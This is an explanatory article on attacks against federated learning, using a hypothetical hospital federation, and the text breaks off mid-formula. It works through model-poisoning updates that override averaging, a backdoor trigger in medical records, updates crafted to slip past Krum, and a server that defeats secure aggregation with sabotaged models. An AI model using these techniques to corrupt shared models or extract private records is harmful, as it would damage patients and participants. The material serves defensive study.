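# Adversarial risks in federated learning and shared cloud training between organisations

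## Who trains together, and what each party can see or change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them step by step until the formula's predictions fit the data. Engineers ordinarily gather all the data in one place first. In federated learning, each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, which merges them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people type passwords and private messages on them. The method lets organisations learn from data they could never pool, but it also lets each of them influence the shared model and learn something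 about the others' data.

Five hypothetical hospitals want to predict which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of discharge. None has enough patients to train a good model alone, and none is allowed to share its records with the others. They hire a company to coordinate the training, and the company rents graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for most model training) from a cloud provider.

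Each hospital is a participant, a device or organisation that trains on its own data and sends in an update, which is the change in the parameters after local training. Many papers call participants "clients". The company runs the server, the party that collects the updates, combines them and returns the shared model. The company is also a tenant on the cloud, a customer whose workload runs on infrastructure that other customers use too.

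### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps, which look like this for the hospitals:

1. The server selects participants. With only five, it takes all of them.
2. It sends each hospital the current parameters and a training program to run.
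3. Each hospital trains on its own records. It goes through them in batches, and after each batch *b* it applies the rule *w* ← *w* − η∇ℓ(*w*; *b*). Here *w* stands for the parameters, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the predictions on that batch are. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far to step the opposite way.
4. Each hospital sends its update to the server, which combines the five.
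5. The server applies the combined change to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The formula for combining updates is the aggregation rule. In federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most widely used rule, it is a weighted mean:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

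The subscript *t* counts rounds, and *K* is the number of participants, here five. Participant *k* holds *n<sub>k</sub>* records out of a total of *n*, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters it ends up with after local training. The shares *n<sub>k</sub>*/*n* add up to one, so the server gets the same answer by starting from the old model and adding the weighted updates:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$$

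Suppose one parameter, the weight the model gives to a patient's living alone, stands at 0.50 at the start of a round.

| Hospital | Records | Share | Update to this parameter | Share × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.040 |
| B | 25,000 | 0.25 | +0.06 | +0.015 |
| C | 20,000 | 0.20 | +0.08 | +0.016 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.004 |
| E | 5,000 | 0.05 | +0.20 | +0.010 |

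The last column adds up to 0.077, and the new value is 0.577. Training a real model means repeating this sum for each of its thousands or millions of parameters.

In each round, a hospital takes *En<sub>k</sub>*/*B* steps, where *E* is the number of passes it makes over its records and *B* is the batch size. Two passes in batches of 100 mean 800 steps at hospital A and 100 at hospital E. If a hospital makes one pass with all its records in a single batch, the update is the gradient multiplied by −η, so "update" can mean either a change in parameters or a gradient.

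Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a useless network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognising networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of a pair performed badly if the two networks had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why everyone receives the same starting model in the second step of the round, so every participant holds a complete copy of the model during training.

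### Many phones, a few organisations, or strangers on one machine

The hospitals form a cross-silo federation, which links anywhere from a few organisations to about a hundred. A cross-device federation runs on personal devices. According to Avent and colleagues, it typically has a million to ten billion of them, and the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and at least one in twenty of the devices picked for a round drops out before it ends. Hospitals are nearly always available, the server can identify each one, and most take part in every round.

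One dishonest phone among millions may have no effect on the model, while one dishonest hospital out of five could have a very large one. The hospital also sees the model change from round to round and can adjust its behaviour as it goes, whereas a phone sees the model at only one moment and its copy soon goes out of date. But the hospitals know one another, can sign contracts and can expel a member, and a phone company doesn't have that kind of control over its users.

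Cross-device federated learning has been moving away from the textbook round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system for its Android keyboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. Special server hardware decrypts the data only for programs that Google has already published. Avent and colleagues had argued against sending raw examples to such hardware because, if its protection failed, an attacker would get more than from gradients. Google's engineers now accept that risk in exchange for faster training and privacy claims that outsiders can check.

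Some partners divide the model instead of the data. One party runs the first layers of a neural network on its own records and passes the intermediate results to another party, which runs the remaining layers. In ordinary cloud training, unrelated tenants train separate models and share only the hardware, but this still creates a risk if the isolation between them fails.

### Powers and motives

In any of these arrangements, someone may damage the model, or use the model or the updates to learn information that the data's owner meant to keep private.

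Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the shared model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training records, for instance by marking readmitted patients as not readmitted. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself before sending it. An attacker could directly send any update that false records would produce, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Avent and colleagues suspected that model poisoning can also do things that data poisoning cannot, but knew of no proof. Model poisoning may still be the rarer threat, since more people can tamper with records than with the training software. Either kind of attack may be untargeted, lowering accuracy in general, or may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses.

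An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it receives, so information can leak without any tampering. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of attacker on a server as one who cannot change the code that runs there but may store everything that arrives and analyse it later. A malicious party can depart from the protocol in any way it likes. A privacy guarantee that holds against an honest-but-curious server may therefore fail if the operator, or someone who has taken the operator's place, deploys different code.

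Using cryptography to hide individual updates from the server helps protect participants' privacy, but it also prevents the server from examining those updates for signs of poisoning.

| Party | What it can read | What it can alter | What it might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant (a hospital) | Its own records; the shared model in every round it joins | Its records, its update, the record count it reports | A model that flatters its own figures; facts about a rival's patients; the finished model for little effort |
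| Server (the company) | Every update in every round, unless cryptography hides them; the model | The choice of participants, the training program, the combined result, the model it sends out | Patient data with commercial value; lower costs from skipping protections |
| Fellow tenant | By design, nothing; traces of other customers' work if isolation is imperfect | By design, nothing; more if isolation fails | A stranger's model or passwords; free computing |
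| Cloud provider | Memory and disks of the machines it rents out, unless the hardware encrypts them | The machines and the software beneath the server | As a firm, its customers' trust; a rogue employee may want data to sell |
| Outsider who has broken in | Whatever the party it broke into can read | Whatever that party can alter | Ransom, resale, sabotage |

Participants' motives are partly guesswork. For example, if an insurer compared each hospital's actual readmissions with the model's forecast, a hospital would gain from a model that predicted many readmissions among its patients. Participants in a cross-silo federation may also be business competitors. Avent and colleagues point out that a firm may worry that rivals who contribute little will receive the same model as everyone else.

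A hospital can also calculate the others' combined contribution. Hospital A knows the parameter before the round (0.50), the parameter after it (0.577) and its own contribution (0.040), so it can subtract to find that the other four together contributed 0.037. In a federation of two, the same subtraction gives the other party's exact update, as long as both know the shares. Four hospitals that pooled their knowledge could work out the fifth's update in the same way.

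Hospital A can also change the parameter by more than its share suggests, because the averaging formula doesn't limit the size of an update. Even hospital E, with a twentieth of the weight, can raise the parameter by 0.1 if it sends +2.0. The server can't count a hospital's records, so it has to rely on the number the hospital reports.

The server can see and change the most. It alone receives each update separately, and it supplies the program that runs on the hospitals' machines. The hospitals see little of what the server does, and Daly and colleagues listed the lack of any good way to verify server-side computation among the main unsolved problems of working systems. Unless special hardware prevents it, the cloud provider hosting the server can in principle do whatever the company can.

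An outsider who breaks into one party's systems gains that party's powers. Avent and colleagues do not distinguish, in describing these threats, between someone who controls a machine by right and someone who has seized it. The hospitals' project involves seven organisations, and an attacker can pick the one with the worst security. In its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the European Union (2025) warns of this weakest link and adds that phones are especially hard to protect because their owners lack an organisation's expertise and resources.

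### Why an unusual update may be honest

A server trying to catch poisoning would look for the update that differs from the rest, which in the example is hospital E's +0.20. But that update could be honest, because hospital E may be a small geriatric hospital where patients who live alone really are readmitted more often.

The general name for this is heterogeneity: differences between the participants' data that make honest updates differ from one another. Federated averaging tries to minimise the average error over all the records,

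$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

where *F<sub>k</sub>* is the average error on participant *k*'s records alone. If someone had dealt the 100,000 records out to the hospitals at random, each *F<sub>k</sub>* would be a fair estimate of *f*, and honest updates would differ only by the luck of the draw. Real hospitals differ in several ways at once. One treats older patients. Another sees fewer readmissions because its region has good home nursing. A third counts a planned return for chemotherapy as a readmission when the others do not, so that identical patients carry different labels. Under such conditions, as McMahan and colleagues note, *F<sub>k</sub>* can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to *f*.

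Common defences ignore outlying updates. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes their assumption that Byzantine updates lie further from honest ones than honest ones lie from each other. A Byzantine participant may send anything, through malice or a fault. The assumption fails when data varies between participants. A filter strict enough to stop a malicious update of +0.20 also excludes the geriatric hospital's, so letting the hospital through means admitting any attacker who keeps to +0.20. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) reports that the defensive rules then in use failed to converge on varied data even when every participant was honest.

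A patient attacker would send updates that resemble honest ones. *ProDiGy* (2025) attributes the difficulty of detecting them to differences between honest gradients, which allow a dishonest gradient to look no more unusual than the rest. If the updates from honest hospitals form two clusters, an attacker can place an update between them, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that a rule which picks the most central update may mistake it for the consensus. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) still describe heterogeneity as a severe limit on robustness. Their remedy is to stop training a single model for everyone, so that participants share most of the model but each keeps a final layer fitted to its own data.

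Inspecting the participants' records would often settle the matter, but federated learning is designed so that they don't have to share them. The European Union lists some substitutes. The server can ask each participant for summary statistics, but a dishonest participant will send whatever statistics suit it, and those from an honest geriatric hospital will look unusual anyway. The server can also test whether including a given update improves the model, though it then needs test data that represent every hospital's patients, including the unusual ones. A third option is to measure how far a participant's training moved the parameters. Some researchers treat a large movement as a sign of good data when all participants' data are alike, while others find that the opposite may be true when the data differ.

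### Kinds of evidence

Judging how far any party can use these powers takes a mix of empirical, mathematical and legal evidence. Proofs establish what no attacker can do, provided that stated assumptions hold. Simulations, in which researchers play all the participants on their own computers, measure how a particular attack fares against a particular defence. They dominate the field because, as Avent and colleagues observe, few researchers have a working federation to experiment on. Finding out whether one tenant can reach another's work requires laboratory tests on real chips. Security audits uncover faults in the systems that providers run, and recorded break-ins show what attackers have done, at least where a victim noticed and published. The agreements and controls of working federations indicate how much organisations will trust each other when real patients or customers are involved.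 The law determines who must answer when something goes wrong.

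## What can be proved about combining updates from dishonest participants

A single dishonest participant can make federated averaging return any value it likes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every linear aggregation rule, meaning any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results:

$$R(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i$$

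In this literature *n* counts participants, not records. *V<sub>i</sub>* is participant *i*'s update and λ<sub>i</sub> is its weight. Suppose participant *n* is dishonest and wants the result to be *U*. It sends

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Bigr)$$

When the server adds everything up, the honest updates cancel and only *U* remains.

Suppose five hospitals have equal weights in the average. For one parameter, the four honest hospitals send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which add up to 4.7. The fifth wants the average to be −5, which requires a total of −25, so it sends −25 − 4.7 = −29.7.

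The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates, but a rough guess works almost as well. If the attacker thinks the honest updates add up to 4.5 and sends −29.5, the average is −4.96. The server could stop this by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but it would first have to identify the attacker.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

In a robust rule, the weight of an update must depend on what the other participants sent. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops the *k* largest and *k* smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where *k* is at least the number of attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules for distributed training.

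Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. The server decides how many Byzantine participants, *f*, it wants to withstand. It then scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

*N*(*i*) contains the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *V<sub>i</sub>*. Krum returns the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. The guarantee requires *n* > 2*f* + 2, so that every update's score includes at least one honest neighbour. It therefore takes at least five hospitals to withstand one attacker and seven to withstand two.

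With *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, each score uses two neighbours:

| Update | Two nearest updates | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| −29.7 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 1,891.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.13 |

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all return 1.1. The trimmed mean drops −29.7 and 1.4 and averages the other three values. The average of the honest updates is 1.175, so all three rules are off by 0.075, whereas plain averaging is off by more than 6.

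The attacker can no longer move the result to −5, but it still has some influence. By choosing its update, it can put the median anywhere from 1.1 to 1.2 and the trimmed mean anywhere from 1.1 to about 1.23. If it sends 0.95, Krum returns 1.0.

Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together to get a dishonest update chosen. A simpler rule might pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose one attacker sends −29.7 as before, and a sixth hospital, also dishonest, sends −5. The first attacker's update is too extreme to be chosen, but it pulls the average of all six updates to exactly −5. The average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the simpler rule picks −5, with a score of about 763 against 979 for the best honest update.

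### Why no rule survives a dishonest half

Suppose that three of six hospitals send 1 and the other three send −5. The server cannot tell from the updates which group is honest. Returning 1 risks an error of 6, while returning the midpoint, −2, gives an error of 3 in either case. The attackers can make the gap between the groups as large as they like, so the error has no upper limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) state in *Robust Distributed Learning* that, in general, no algorithm can offer a meaningful guarantee once half or more of the participants are Byzantine.

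To get past one half, the server needs information that doesn't come from the participants' updates. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server's operator collect a small set of clean training records, the root dataset. In every round the server trains on these records and obtains its own update, *g*<sub>0</sub>. It then gives each participant's update *g<sub>i</sub>* a trust score,

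$$T_i=\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(g_i,g_0)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. Finally, the server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the average, weighted by trust:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

If the server's own update for the example parameter were 0.9, the attacker's −29.7 would get a trust score of zero. An attacker who sent +29.7 would get full trust, but rescaling would reduce the update to 0.9.

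Cao and colleagues report that, in simulations, fewer than 100 root records were enough to defend against attack when 40 to 60% of participants were malicious. In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) claim success when 90% are malicious. Their server gives every participant the same extra records to train on, then rejects any model whose confidence on those records looks wrong. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add synthetic records to a small clean dataset and also check whether an update makes the model less fair to a demographic group.

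All these schemes rely on the operator's data, where other defences rely on an honest majority. FLTrust needs root data that roughly resemble the participants' combined data, so the company running the hospitals' project would have to obtain suitable patient records. If it got them from ordinary hospitals, an honest geriatric hospital's update might point away from the server's and lose most of its weight. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier defences based on trusted data degrade badly when participants' data differ strongly.

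### The error that remains when honest hospitals differ

If all the hospitals drew their patients from the same population, collecting more records would bring honest updates closer together and make it harder for attackers to disguise theirs. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* shows that, under the trimmed mean, the attackers' contribution to the error is proportional to α/√*r*, where α is the fraction of attackers and *r* is the number of records each participant holds. Quadrupling each participant's records would therefore halve that contribution.

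This stops working when the hospitals' patients differ. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved as much in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Let *F<sub>i</sub>* be the loss on participant *i*'s data, *F* the average loss over the set *H* of honest participants, and δ the fraction of participants that are Byzantine. The number ζ² limits how much honest gradients may disagree, whatever the parameters *w*:

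$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F(w)\rVert^2\le\zeta^2$$

For any training algorithm, there are participants who satisfy this condition and for whom the final model ŵ has an expected squared gradient of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla F(\hat w)\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}$$

The gradient would be zero at the best model, so training ends some distance from it, however many rounds it runs.

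The proof compares two situations in which the server receives identical updates. Suppose the weight given to living alone should be 0.5 for the patients of hospitals A to D, each of which has the loss ½(*w* − 0.5)². In the first situation, hospital E is an honest geriatric hospital whose patients need a weight of 1.5, with the loss ½(*w* − 1.5)², and the best shared value is the average of the five, 0.7. In the second, E is an attacker who sends exactly what the geriatric hospital would send, and the best value for the honest hospitals is 0.5.

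The server receives the same updates in both situations, so its algorithm cannot distinguish them. Any value it returns is at least 0.1 from the right answer in one of them. Here δ is 0.2 and a ζ² of 0.2 bounds the hospitals' disagreement, so the formula gives 0.01, the square of that 0.1 error.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0.5. They discard hospital E's update whether or not E is lying, so its patients get a model that does not reflect how they differ from patients elsewhere. Plain averaging gives 0.7 and counts E's update at full weight in both cases.

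An attacker can exploit heterogeneity without sending anything unusual. Suppose four honest hospitals send updates, two of +1 and two of −1, so the honest average is 0. If an attacker copies one of the +1 updates, the median and Krum both return +1, while plain averaging returns 0.2. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a mimic attack. No filter can catch it by examining that round's updates, because the attacker's update is identical to an honest one.

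Training can avoid the lower bound if one model can fit every honest participant's data perfectly. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, so the hospitals' disagreement fades as training proceeds and an attacker's updates become easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the optimum in this case if there are few enough attackers relative to the disagreement. They argue that very large neural networks can typically fit all the data this well. Hospital data may be harder to fit, since no single model can perfectly fit data from hospitals that count readmissions differently.

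### How far a rule can stray

The original case for Krum had a gap. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, it overlooked that Krum picks an update after seeing all of them, so the chosen one need not be as accurate as a typical honest update. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a definition that avoids the problem because it holds for every possible set of updates. A rule *R* is (*f*, κ)-robust if, for any updates *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* and any group *S* of *n* − *f* participants,

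$$\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2$$

The left side is the squared distance between the rule's result and the group's average update, x̄<sub>S</sub>. The right side is κ times the group's variance. Since the server doesn't know who is honest, the inequality has to hold for every group that might be the honest one. A smaller κ is better because, after many rounds of gradient descent, the squared gradient is at most about 4κζ².

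No rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). Suppose four hospitals send 0 and one sends 1. If the four are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return their average, 0. It must also return 0 if the honest group is the hospital that sent 1 and three of the others, because it receives the same updates. That group's average is 0.25 and its variance is 0.1875, so the squared error of 0.0625 is a third of the variance. κ must therefore be at least a third, which matches the formula for *n* = 5 and *f* = 1. This lower bound grows without limit as *f* approaches half of *n*.

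When attackers are few, Krum and the median don't come close to this limit. *Fixing by Mixing* corrects this with a preliminary step, nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates nearest to it, itself included. In the running example, mixing changes each honest update to 1.175 and the attacker's to −6.6. The median or Krum then returns 1.175, the exact average of the honest updates.

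*Robust Distributed Learning* shows that one half is too generous a limit for some kinds of heterogeneity. A fixed ζ² rules out even simple regression problems, where the participants' gradients can disagree more and more as the model moves away from the optimum. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues therefore let the permitted disagreement grow with the average gradient, from ζ² to ζ² + *B*²‖∇*F*(*w*)‖². Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

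$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

If *B* is zero, the limit is the usual one half. If *B*² is 2, the limit is one quarter. If *B*² is 3, even one attacker among five hospitals is too many. This result may explain why, in an experiment where each participant held images of only one digit, four robust rules failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the federation.

### What the constants mean for a small federation

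Many of these theorems describe how errors grow but leave out constant factors, which matter a great deal in a federation of five. For example, the theorem on nearest-neighbour mixing guarantees that κ after mixing is at most 8*f*(κ + 1)/(*n* − *f*). With five hospitals and one attacker, this bound is 2(κ + 1), which is worse than the original κ. The bound can guarantee an improvement only when there are more than nine participants for every attacker. Mixing may still help a smaller group, as it did in the earlier example, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

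Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give formulas precise enough to evaluate for small groups. They define κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule is robust, and they give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum, which practitioners already preferred, averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of returning just one. The table evaluates their bounds for Krum and for MultiKrum averaging *n* − *f* updates. The paper's version of the Krum score counts one more neighbour than the original.

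| Participants | Attackers | Lowest possible κ* for any rule | Krum's κ* lies between | MultiKrum's κ* lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 and 7.77 | 1.33 and 4.43 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 and 9.71 | 2.67 and 7.13 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.33 and 10.20 | 3.00 and 7.79 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.90 and 6.15 | 0.22 and 1.92 |
| 20 | 8 | 2.00 | 3.00 and 17.49 | 2.00 and 17.26 |

For comparison, a server that knew which hospitals were honest and used the update from one of them, chosen at random, would have an average squared error equal to the variance, a ratio of 1. With five hospitals, the worst-case error of both rules is at least that large. With one attacker, MultiKrum's guarantee is much more useful to twenty hospitals than to five.

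The gap between the bounds also affects the guarantee for training, which in *Robust Distributed Learning* requires κ*B*² to be below 1. With one attacker among five hospitals, an ideal rule would meet this condition for any *B*² below 3, but the proven κ for MultiKrum, 4.43, covers only *B*² below about 0.23. Hospitals would also struggle to check whether they meet the condition, because measuring *B* requires honest gradients from everyone.

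### Attacks and systems outside the theorems

A model with a backdoor can satisfy every inequality so far, because the theorems limit only the average loss on honest participants' records, or the size of its gradient. Suppose an attacker trains the model to predict "no readmission" whenever a record contains a certain rare combination of codes. If no honest participant's record contains that combination, the backdoor needn't change this average loss. Karimireddy and colleagues exclude backdoors from their analysis because they study the model's overall accuracy, not its behaviour on a chosen subset of cases.

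Larger models also let an attacker shift a single parameter further without Krum rejecting the update. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each varying independently between honest updates with a standard deviation of 0.001. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2. An attacker who knows the honest average can send it with one parameter shifted by 0.9, which is 900 times the standard deviation. The squared distance from this update to an honest one is about 1.81, so Krum will select it over the honest updates.

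The median and trimmed mean would stop that particular shift because they check each parameter separately, but small errors in many parameters can add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the median and trimmed mean with the best achievable rule, assuming only a limit on how much honest gradients vary in any one direction. Their worst-case error is √*d* times that of the best rule, where *d* is the number of parameters, so it is a thousand times larger for a model with a million parameters. *Fixing by Mixing* reports no such dependence on *d*, but it measures error relative to the total variance across all parameters, which can itself grow with *d*.

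Working federations differ from the mathematical model in other ways. The convergence theorems mostly assume that each participant sends a gradient, or a running average of gradients, after every step. In federated averaging, hospitals take many steps before sending an update, and larger hospitals take more, so their updates may differ for that reason alone. The theorems also weight participants equally, which stops a hospital from gaining influence by overstating how many records it has but gives the smallest hospital as much influence as the largest. The server also has to choose *f* in advance. If it sets *f* to 1 and two hospitals collude, the guarantee no longer applies.

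All these rules also assume an honest server that can read every update, which conflicts with keeping the updates secret from it.

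## What can be proved about keeping updates secret

A server that reads each hospital's update separately can sometimes reconstruct patient records from it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a version designed for phones, and many later systems build on it.

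### Masks that cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 5 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 3 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. In each pair, the hospital whose letter comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

| Hospital | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
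|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +3 +8 | 15 |
| B | 7 | −3 +6 | 10 |
| C | 5 | −8 −6 | −9 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The server adds up the messages and gets the true sum, because each mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

Masks made of ordinary numbers reveal a little about the values they hide. If every mask lies between 0 and 9 and A sends 22, A's value must be at least 4. The protocol therefore works modulo a fixed number *R*, keeping only the remainder after division by *R*. With *R* = 100, C sends 91 instead of −9, and the server's total of 116 becomes 16. If the masks are uniformly random between 0 and 99, so is each message, whatever the value behind it. *R* must be larger than the largest possible sum, and the hospitals must first convert their updates to whole numbers in a fixed range.

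Federated averaging also needs a weight for each update. Each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it, and sends that number as another masked value. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of records, and can no longer see how many records each hospital claims to have.

A real update needs a mask value for every parameter, and exchanging millions of random numbers with every other hospital would be slow. Instead, each hospital keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Two hospitals can then compute the same secret number, each from its own secret key and the other's public key, while anyone who sees only the public keys cannot. Both use this number as the seed for a generator that produces as many mask values as they need. Privacy now depends on the assumption that nobody has the computing power to break the key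 exchange or the generator.

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 phones with about a million 16-bit values each would send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. For five hospitals, their formula gives about 1.19 times as much. Many protocols repeat the seed negotiation in every round, which requires a lot of resources when the group is large. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes doing it only once.

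If C disconnects after agreeing on its masks, the messages from A and B add up to 25 instead of 11, because nothing cancels the 8 and the 6. Each participant therefore splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives one to each of the others. The shares are points on a curve, and the secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. If the curve is a straight line, any two shares determine it, while a single share fits every possible secret. More complicated curves require more shares. When C drops out, the others send their shares of C's key to the server, which uses them to rebuild C's masks and subtracts 14.

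This creates a new danger if C's message is only late. When −9 arrives, the server has already rebuilt the masks, so it can add 14 and read C's value. Each participant therefore adds a second, private random mask and also splits it into shares for the others. The others reveal their shares of a participant's key if it dropped out, or of its private mask if its message arrived, but never both.

If the server is honest but curious, recovery must require shares from more than half of the participants. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, the threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who has dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some participants. Hospitals might not need such a complex protocol. *FederBoost* (2020) uses a much simpler one because it assumes that large organisations will stay online.

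### What the sum gives away

Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns nothing about individual updates except what it can infer from their sum. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard whose model has, for each word, a parameter that changes only if someone typed that word. The server can infer from the sum that at least one person typed the word, but not who did.

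The sum can reveal more when the group is small. If hospital E is the only one that treats a certain rare disease, any change in a parameter tied to that disease must come from E. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop four colluding hospitals from working out the fifth's update by subtracting their own updates from the sum. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) put the minimum group size for acceptable privacy and accuracy at between 100 and 10,000, depending on the application.

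### A server that cheats

A malicious server can choose who takes part. If it runs a round with A, B and C and gets a total of 16, then repeats it with only A and B and gets 11, C's value must be 5. This works only if hospitals A and B compute the same updates both times. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, describe an earlier attack of this kind, in which the server sent out the same model every round and the participants had to train on the same data each time. Phones rarely meet that condition, but a hospital that trains on all its records at once might.

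The server could also invent participants. It passes the public keys between the hospitals, so if C can't check whose keys it has received, the server can pose as both A and B and remove all of C's masks. Bonawitz and colleagues tolerated this risk because phones have no built-in way to authenticate one another, but hospitals could exchange keys in person.

Pasquini and colleagues showed how a server can get around secure aggregation even if the cryptography is perfect and every participant is genuine. The server sends the real model to its target, C, and a sabotaged model to A and B. In many neural networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. If the server sets a layer's weights to zero and its other parameters to zero or less, no patient record can activate the layer. Disabling layers this way can make the gradient zero whatever the data. A and B then contribute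 only masks, which cancel, so the sum is C's update. The attack takes one round and works with any number of participants.

A and B could notice that all their gradients are zero. A subtler version of the attack interferes with as few as two parameters. In the target's copy of the model, those parameters receive a gradient only if the training batch contains a particular image, and in everyone else's copy they never receive one. In tests on three image datasets, Pasquini and colleagues could tell whether the image was in the target's batch with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128 images. They never missed an image that was in the batch, but similar images sometimes caused false alarms.

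Their remedies rely on participants knowing one another's genuine public keys. The hospitals can sign and compare short fingerprints of the models they received, but this takes an extra exchange of messages. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also recommend checking that everyone has the same model. Alternatively, each pair of hospitals can compute its masks from both the shared seed and the model, so the masks cancel only if both received the same parameters. This needs no extra exchange. The server could still send the same doctored model to everyone, but it would get back only the sum of all the hospitals' updates.

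### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the sum, or the finished model, can reveal. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent datasets *D* and *D*′ and any set *S* of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Two datasets are adjacent if they differ only in the thing that needs protection, such as a single patient's record. If ε is 0.5, replacing that record can make an output at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Anyone who sees the output can therefore learn very little about the record.

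The usual method has two steps. Clipping shrinks any gradient *g* that is longer than a limit *C*:

$$g\ \leftarrow\ g\cdot\min\Bigl(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\Bigr)$$

Replacing one clipped gradient with another can change an average of *N* gradients by at most 2*C*/*N*. Random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution then hides a change of that size. If Δ is the largest possible change, a standard result says that for ε below 1 it is enough to add noise to every parameter with the standard deviation

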